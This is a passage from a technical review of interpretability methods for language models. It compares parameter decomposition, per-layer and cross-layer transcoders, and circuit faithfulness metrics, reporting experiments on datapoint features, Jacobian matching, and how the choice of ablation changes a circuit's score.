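Each rank-one part, called a subcomponent, reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix. The remainder $\Delta$ is defined as the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it to them gives the matrix exactly.

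Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and give its activations to a second network, the causal importance network. For each part at each token, this network outputs a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the model needs the whole part, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference.
2. Choose a mask for each part, $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, with $r_c$ between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps a mask of 1, while a part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0.
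3. Build the masked matrices $W'(r) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + r_\Delta \Delta$ and run the model with them.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the original model, and adjust the parts and the importance network to reduce the loss.

Let $D(r)$ be the average KL divergence between the original predictions and those with masks $r$. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the batch, $M$ the number of weights, and $S_c = \sum_n g_{c,n}^{\,p}$ a measure of how often part $c$ is important. The loss is

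$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_r[D(r)] + \tfrac12 \max_r D(r) + \frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_c S_c + \frac{\beta_2}{N}\sum_c S_c \log_2(1 + S_c) + \frac{\beta_3}{M}\sum_{\text{matrices}}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The third term, for minimality, stops the importance network from marking every part as essential, which would fix every part's mask at 1. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the term closer to counting the parts in use. The last term stops $\Delta$ from absorbing computation that the parts should explain, which it could otherwise do because it may have any rank.

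The fourth term, the frequency term, discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that did one job when the dot product with $v_c$ was positive and another when it was negative, the same ambiguity that affects eigenvectors in bilinear layers. Suppose such a part is important on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the minimality term proportional to 8, but lowers the frequency term from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$, so training favours the split.

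#### Why the masks vary

A lookup table, with a separate part for each training input, would pass a test that only switches off all the unimportant parts together and checks the output. Suppose the true matrix is the two-by-two identity $I$, and the training inputs are the three directions $f_1, f_2, f_3$ from the earlier example. A false decomposition gives each input $f_i$ its own part, $f_i f_i^\top$. These parts sum to $\tfrac32 I$, so two further parts that sum to $-\tfrac12 I$ make the total correct. On $f_1$, the decomposition marks every part except $f_1 f_1^\top$ as unimportant, and that part alone returns exactly $f_1$, as the true matrix does.

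If we now vary the supposedly unimportant parts, the output changes. Keeping the parts for $f_2$ and $f_3$ but dropping the correction gives $1.5 f_1$, and keeping only the correction gives $0.5 f_1$. Random masks give an average squared error of $1/16$, and the worst masks give $1/4$. Random ablation therefore detects the false split but underestimates the worst-case error, which is why VPD adds the adversarial term. For this term, an optimiser searches for harmful masks by gradient ascent, taking three steps for each training step.

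An unrestricted adversary would make even good decompositions fail the test. In a model with superposition, inactive parts each add a little noise, and most of it cancels. The adversary could keep only the parts whose noise pushes the output in one direction, so that the noise adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate decompositions with an adversary that must use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur across texts.

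### Results on a small language model

The decomposed model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Each of its MLPs has 3,072 neurons and no gate. The decomposition covers all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts available, about 10,000 stayed in use. Processing a token takes 205 of these on average across the whole model.

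The table shows the model's next-token loss under different masks, with the remainders removed. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks on unimportant parts | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
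| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Together, the parts almost fully reproduce the model. Using only the important ones raises the loss by 0.23, a large increase when measured in training. Random masks do better because they leave many "unimportant" parts partly on, so some of those parts must contribute.

Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition isn't robust at 160 steps. They expect that better training could improve robustness, but don't know how much an analyst should require.

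#### Comparison with transcoders

VPD's developers also compared it with transcoders, only on this one model. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders and replaced all four MLPs at once. With each method's usual training objective, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP output or the total number of active parameters.

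This test favours VPD under the usual objectives, because VPD is trained on the model's final predictions while transcoders are trained to match each MLP's output. The developers therefore also trained transcoders on the final predictions, under three conditions. In the first, each transcoder received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the second, each received the original model's activations. In the third, they replaced only one MLP at a time. The figures below show how much the loss increased with per-layer transcoders, and with VPD for comparison.

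| Training condition | Tested under the same condition | Tested under a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs include earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer does best in every comparison, but its results vary little between conditions. The transcoders that trained together seem to have learned to correct one another's errors, which helps prediction but isn't what the original MLPs do. VPD's developers attribute its stability to its use of pieces of the original weights and to its training, which masks random subsets of matrices and so resembles all three conditions. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it includes no transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions. The transcoders also trained on 500 million tokens, while the VPD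 run processed about 13 billion.

To compare interpretability, the developers gave a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features trained on the final predictions. This comparison ignores importance values below 0.1, and the scores were much lower without that cutoff. The cutoff seems reasonable, since dropping those small values raised the model's loss by only 0.01.

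Another experiment tested for feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. When the number of available parts varied from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a different criterion from the one that gave 10,000). Transcoders used almost all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that the varying masks work as intended, and it agrees with the results from the toy models.

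### A circuit for predicting "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To find the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and fitted new importance values for this one output, again with random and adversarial masks. That left 150 parts, counted separately at each token. They connected these with gradient attributions and followed the two strongest routes:

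- In the first MLP, one part of the up projection reads "princess", and one part of the down projection passes on a signal associated with women. The last attention layer then moves this signal to the position of "lost", where it promotes "her". Removing the attention part that writes the result changes the model's top prediction to "his".
- In the third MLP, one part of the up projection responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like" but not on the second. It feeds a part of the down projection that matters when an object pronoun is about to follow.

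Without random or adversarial masks, the same fitting procedure kept only six parts, nearly all of them from these two routes. With just those six, the model gives "her" a probability of 89.5%, more than the original model does. But if an adversary chooses the masks for the other parts, the probability drops below 0.05%. The six parts can produce the word when everything else is off, but the full model also needs other parts to suppress competing predictions. Under adversarial masks, the 150-part circuit still gives "her" 44.3%, though the researchers don't claim to understand all of it.

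A second example tests MLP parts more directly. In a piece of mathematical notation, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with 54.7% probability. Removing one down-projection part from each of the last two MLPs lowers this to 4.6% and shifts probability to other closing marks, such as a round bracket. Without these parts, the model apparently still represents that something needs closing, but not which kind of bracket.

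### Editing the weights by hand

If a part really reads one direction and writes another, we should be able to change what it writes and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a down-projection part in the third MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". If $\hat u_o$ is the unit vector that the model uses to score the token "o", the edit is

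$$W_{\text{new}} = W - (u_c + \alpha\,\hat u_o)\,v_c^\top.$$

This removes the old part and adds one that writes $-\alpha\,\hat u_o$. The minus sign is needed because the dot product with $v_c$ is negative on emoticons. The two signs cancel, so the score of "o" rises.

The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters (small low-rank additions to a weight matrix) to make the same change. An adapter trained on ten examples caused less disturbance than the hand edit in the surrounding text but more across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples caused less in both. The researchers say they chose the task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons. The edit supports their reading of this part, but it gives little reason to prefer hand edits when training examples are available.

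*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon study of the same model, instead used the parts to guide training. It reports that performance improved after the author limited training to a single part whose description mentioned only German.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious limit is scale. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but in the paper they expect new problems in larger models. The method also takes considerable compute. Based on the dimensions given in the paper, the causal importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition used 13 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as the model was trained on. To save compute, the developers suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts,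 which would recover only the parts that matter for those texts.

That suggestion also shows how the method depends on data. The parts and the remainder add up to the original weights whatever the input, so using all of them reproduces the original model even on unfamiliar text, such as chess notation. But the importance network may wrongly predict which parts an unfamiliar input needs. Also, if the model never uses a mechanism on the text used for the decomposition, nothing in the training favors giving that mechanism its own part, and it could be scattered across several.

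VPD also leaves the activation function unchanged. It splits the matrices on either side, and the analyst connects the parts with gradient attributions, which describe only the current input. In the toy layer $n \times b$, each matrix is already a single part. All the parts are important at $(1, 1)$, and none is important on the other three binary inputs, where the output is zero whatever the masks are. The averaging layer needs a part at $(1, 0)$, so the analyst can tell the two layers apart by comparing importance values across several inputs. But a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$ gives the same pattern as $n \times b$, so the values don't show how the inputs combine. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show influence between parts but not the functions that connect them. They have some early evidence, which they describe as far from definitive, that parts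 interact more simply than they might have.

More fundamentally, a network may not have such parts at all. When the developers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. It was 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.44 for per-layer transcoders trained on the final predictions. The low similarity between decompositions also weakens one of the developers' tests for feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the parts in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, compared with 57% for transcoders, but a match required a similarity above 0.5, so many parts may have had no match at all.

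Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to how it computes. They value consistency between runs, but consider mechanistic faithfulness closer to the real goal. On this view, if another run divides the same matrix differently, finding a part for "object pronoun ahead" shows that the weights can be divided that way, but not that that part functions as a unit in the model.

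## Checking that the explanation uses the model's own mechanism

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains. If its features make sense and add up to the vector, that description holds even if the model never computes with those features. A transcoder stands in for a computation, so it can also be mechanistically unfaithful, using a different mechanism from the model's even when its features are clear and its outputs are accurate. Olah writes that he underestimated how large a change this was when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024.

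A per-layer transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the MLP's, because the transcoder has only one nonlinear step before its output must match the MLP's. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the mechanisms can still differ within that one step. For example, the transcoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$ matched the toy layer only because its training text never contained $(1, 0)$.

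Gradient scores and direct readings of the weights are less likely to describe a mechanism the model doesn't use, because they use the model's own layer. Nobody can directly check whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as a commercial model, because the commercial model's true mechanism is unknown. Researchers have therefore trained transcoders on small models whose mechanism they know.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

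Olah used a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, most coordinates are zero and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this layer with the tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly these two features for each coordinate.

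He then replaced 5% of the inputs with one fixed vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this feature has a value of 1 on $p$ and writes the correct output, $(1, 1, 1)$. It is off if only one of the three coordinates is active. The original layer treats the coordinates independently and has nothing that corresponds to $p$, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the layer did not. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. (If the model itself had memorised $p$, such a feature would be correct.)

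Two conditions are necessary for a false datapoint feature. The transcoder's training data must repeat an input, and the training must reward sparsity. On $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features and the memorised one needs only one. When Olah varied both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised. He measured memorisation by how much better a feature's output matches $p$ as a whole than any single coordinate of it:

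$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p) \cdot \tfrac{p}{\|p\|} - \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\Big).$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is what feature $f$ writes on $p$, and $e_j$ is the unit vector for coordinate $j$. A feature that writes $(1, 1, 1)$ scores $\sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$, and one that writes $(1, 0, 0)$ scores 0.

Memorising $p$ also distorts the ordinary features. The features for the first three coordinates rotated so that they stay off on $p$, where they would otherwise duplicate the datapoint feature. For non-negative inputs, one rotated feature could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, which still equals $x_1$ when the other two coordinates are zero. But with three features like this, the transcoder would turn $(1, 1, 0)$ into $(0.4, 0.4, 0)$. Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so these mistakes would barely raise the average error.

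Olah describes the note as "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like experiments shared at a lab meeting. The note shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful in this way, but not how often real ones are. Both conditions are easy to meet, though, because web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and legal notices, and transcoder training rewards sparsity.

### Comparing the Jacobians

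The outputs on $p$ are identical, but the gradients are not. On the first three coordinates, the Jacobians (the matrices of gradients from input to output) at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = p\,p^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends only on its own input in the original layer, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is $3/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.58$, although the reconstruction error at this point is zero.

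Olah argues that the Jacobian is a good summary of a single layer's mechanism. The weights are a poor basis for comparison, because we can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what a ReLU layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian. The Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together on each input.

He therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

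$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, but a random vector $v$ gives the same quantity on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2.$$

The constant $K$ is 1 if the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term needs only the effect of one small change to the input, which takes little computation.

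With this penalty, called Jacobian matching, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated. The transcoder can also lower the Jacobian matching penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias contributes a large gradient while barely activating, so an ordinary L1 sparsity penalty barely penalizes it. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to counting active features.

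In a model with superposition, a perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's may not be desirable. Suppose the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the other features those neurons help represent. The small components are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy them too.

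Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, another preliminary note, measured the similarity of Jacobians in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had used. Larger transcoders seemed to be less faithful than smaller ones. A different substitute was more faithful with the same number of active parts. It is a sum of small linear maps, each with its own gate:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

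The comparison favours linear maps over transcoders. Each active transcoder feature adds a matrix of rank one to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 88 active features can't have a Jacobian of rank above 88. A single linear map can have a much higher rank, up to 512 in the versions trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A low score for a transcoder may therefore reflect its sparsity rather than a wrong mechanism. But the rank limit depends on the number of active features, not on the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse. Lindsey and colleagues also found it harder to interpret what a linear map does than to interpret when it is active.

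### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a layer

The limit of one nonlinear step per layer doesn't hold for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what follows from this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

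for four inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$. The second MLP has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

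The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

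A circuit drawn from this CLT leads straight from the inputs to the answer, which implies that the second MLP doesn't need $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Setting these four to zero before the second MLP in the original network always gives $i = 0$, so this implication is false. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network had the correct structure, since their second-layer features take only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input.

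#### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty for a CLT feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. By Pythagoras, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt N$, while $N$ separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of $N$.

When both XORs are true in the hand-built network, copying the original neurons takes three active features, each with a decoder of length 1, so the sparsity penalty is 3. One lookup feature that writes the same three values has a penalty of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. These figures ignore the tanh and any rescaling of the data. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it adds no penalty for the extra decoders.

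The penalty therefore favours moving computation into early features wherever a shallow shortcut exists. A lookup table for 16 possible inputs needs few features, but a shortcut for a complicated function may need far more than the CLT has, which limits the effect in a real model.

Lange and colleagues suggest, but had not tested, penalising each layer's decoder separately, so that a feature that writes to $N$ layers receives a penalty of $N$. A reader who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but would still allow shortcuts within that range.

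#### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with matching setups and 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. We would expect this difference from the shortcut argument, but even a faithful CLT would have somewhat more active features in early layers, because it merges repeated features into early ones, as in the Copenhagen example.

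For Gemma 2 2B, they used publicly available transcoders and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the model's top prediction. The cumulative contribution grew steadily with depth in the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. Different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder, so some of the difference may come from how they were trained.

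They also examined why Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders pointed to two groups of features, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. Making the second group's activations negative changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a licence the researchers had made up. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

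The intervention is good evidence that the model can use a general verb feature here. Still, Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which graph is right because the model's mechanism isn't known. One reader objected that the example may show only that this CLT missed one feature.

Some readers also questioned whether it matters that the CLT uses one step in the Boolean test, since a single layer can compute the expression. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model reached its answer, and this model used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than $\pm1$. A calculation by hand suggests that such values would expose wrong predictions. If the lookup table consists of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ and the equivalent features for the other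 three true combinations, then on $(1.5, -1.5, 0.1, -0.1)$ the original network gives $i = 1$ and the table gives 0.2. The reply to this objection was that two different circuits can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication do, so faithfulness requires more than correct outputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have similar preliminary evidence. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections are not faithful. However, a feature that correctly combines neurons from several layers might also resemble no single one of them.

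#### A partly known circuit in GPT-2

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a case between toy models and models nobody understands. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 small and applied it to the greater-than task, where the original manual analysis had traced the comparison of years to particular neurons.

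The CLT's relevant features were less tidy than the neurons. The highest-ranked feature for one answer mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the start year. Another affected the output only for start years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. The last two look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. But Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and selecting them over many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

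A lookup table can also describe the right mechanism clumsily, which Olah treats as a separate and less serious failure. For example, Lindsey and colleagues think the "6 plus 9" addition features described earlier are accurate in some sense, but suspect that these features miss a geometric structure the model uses for all numbers.

### A language model with known parts

Hand-built networks don't process language, and language models normally don't have known parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model that has both. It has five layers, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a training set of short children's stories. Each MLP computes

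$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

with 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active are kept at each token. The output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are designed to recover.

To serve as an answer key, the neurons should also be interpretable. In an automated test, a language model described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

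Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle MLP, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, the same as the real layer. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar direction, and averaged these similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \cos(u_i, r_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of neuron $i$ and $r_j$ that of feature $j$. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its similarity to the neurons' output directions was 52.6% higher. It also did better with other sparsity levels and with two other sparsity methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The table shows averages over three seeds.

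| Sparsity setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Output similarity, transcoder | Output similarity, SAE | Input similarity, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
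| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder did better even though its task is harder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE can use any set of directions that add up to the output, whereas the transcoder must also respond to the input as the MLP does.

This is good evidence for preferring transcoders to SAEs as a description of what an MLP computes. However, with eight active features, the transcoder's input directions had an average similarity of only 0.56 to the real ones, even though it had exactly the right form, size and sparsity and its error was about 1%. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.25. The scoring is also lenient, because one feature can match a neuron's input direction and a different feature its output direction. On the other hand, about 3.5% of the model's neurons are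 almost never active, and no method trained on activations could recover those.

The test also covers only one layer of one small model, and no cross-layer transcoders. In a real model, the analyst doesn't know the right number of features, the MLP is usually gated, and many neurons are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. They did not test whether a transcoder trained on this MLP could separate the original neurons again, which would have been closer to the usual task.

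### Checks for a model whose mechanism is unknown

Together, these experiments suggest four checks for an analyst who wants to rely on a circuit, but none of the experiments provides a test that certifies a transcoder.

1. *Train the transcoder twice with different random seeds.* Match the features of the two runs as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, and treat those without a match as possible accidents of training. A match doesn't prove that a feature is faithful, because both runs share the same text and the same penalty. If repeated text and sparsity pressure produce a datapoint feature in one run, they will probably produce it in the other.
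2. *Compare the Jacobians on the prompts to be explained.* Make small random changes to the MLP's input and compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond. This can reveal a datapoint feature when the outputs agree. A perfect score isn't a sensible target, given superposition and the limit on rank; real transcoders can score as low as 0.3. It is more informative to compare several transcoders that have the same number of active features.
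3. *Ablate intermediate features in the original model.* If the circuit leads directly from an early feature to the output, remove the suspected intermediate step before the next layer reads it. A changed answer means that the circuit has left something out. If the circuit does include the step, check that removing it has the predicted effect. An ablation can fail to reveal a missing part when another part compensates, which is one reason why parameter decomposition also searches for the most harmful combinations.
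4. *Trace the same prompt with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.* Compare how many features are active in each layer and how much each layer contributes to the answer. A CLT with almost no active features in a layer whose neurons are clearly active is a warning sign. So is an intermediate feature that appears only in the per-layer graph.

When the two graphs in the last check disagree, ablation can help decide between them. Suppose the per-layer graph has a "Texas" feature between "Dallas" and "Austin", while the CLT graph connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The analyst can remove the Texas direction from the original model's residual stream after the layer that writes it. If the model still outputs "Austin" with the same probability as before, the direct connection becomes more plausible. If it outputs another capital, the CLT has left out a step that the model uses.

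## Checking how much of the layer is left unexplained

An explanation can follow the model's own mechanism and still cover only a small part of it. Each method leaves something out at a different point. A gradient circuit drops every component whose score falls below a threshold. A transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and the analyst then reads only some of its active features. A bilinear decomposition is exact until the analyst keeps only the first few eigenvectors. Parameter decomposition leaves a remainder matrix. Researchers have measures for all of these gaps, but the measures use different scales.

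### Scoring a circuit and its complement

To score a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues hold every node outside it at its average value and measure the task metric on held-out prompts. Let $m(C)$ be the result, $m(M)$ the metric for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the metric when every node is at its average. Circuit faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Faithfulness compares only behaviour, as does the measure that Hanna and colleagues used.

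A faithful circuit can still miss a backup mechanism. Suppose a layer outputs $\max(n, b)$, and we ablate inputs by setting them to zero. When $n = b = 1$, the circuit $\{n\}$ has a faithfulness of 1, although $b$ alone would have produced the same output. Marks and colleagues therefore also measure completeness, which they define as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, $f(M \setminus C)$, with 0 being the best value. Here the complement $\{b\}$ scores 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

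The layer $n \times b$ has the opposite problem. The complement of $\{n\}$ gets a perfect score of 0, but $\{n\}$ also scores 0 because neither input has an effect without the other, so an analyst needs both scores.

For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, removing a few nodes from the feature circuit destroyed the model's performance, while the same damage required removing hundreds of neurons. The circuit therefore contains something the task depends on. A person may not be able to understand all of it, though, because some of the nodes are error terms, which cover the 1% to 15% of the variance that the SAEs missed.

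### How the ablation changes the score

Take $n \times b$ again, and suppose that every test prompt makes a negative word likely, so $b$ is always 1, while half of the prompts contain a negation. We score the circuit $\{n\}$ at $(1, 1)$:

| Value given to ablated inputs | Circuit $\{n\}$ | Empty circuit | Full layer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the prompts | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

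Averaging leaves $b$ at 1, so the circuit doesn't need to include $b$. Both scores are correct. Zero ablation tests what the layer needs to produce the output at all, while average ablation tests what distinguishes one of these prompts from another.

The same thing happens in real models, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found. They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then rescored the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%:

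- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Ablating every token position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit's specification, lowered it.
- Replacing activations with their values on a corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than taking the percentage of the averages.

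The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches the model on average can therefore be wrong on many individual prompts.

Even when a circuit is known, the result of testing it depends on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge is therefore essential under zero ablation but irrelevant when its values are replaced with those from another input. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these models, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them by the same kind of ablation the methods used.

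Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixed the test procedure and split circuit faithfulness into two measures. Suppose a model contains a component that works against the right answer. A circuit without it might have a faithfulness of 1.2, which is good if we want the parts that help performance but bad if we want to describe what the model does. The benchmark therefore reports both

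$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR rewards a score of 1.2, and CMD counts it as an error of 0.2. In practice, they approximate the integrals from ten circuit sizes.

The table shows results for edge attribution patching with three ablations. The middle column is the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. The last column is the probability, in a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a false one.

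| Ablation used to find the circuit | CMD (0 is best) | True edge ranked above false (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
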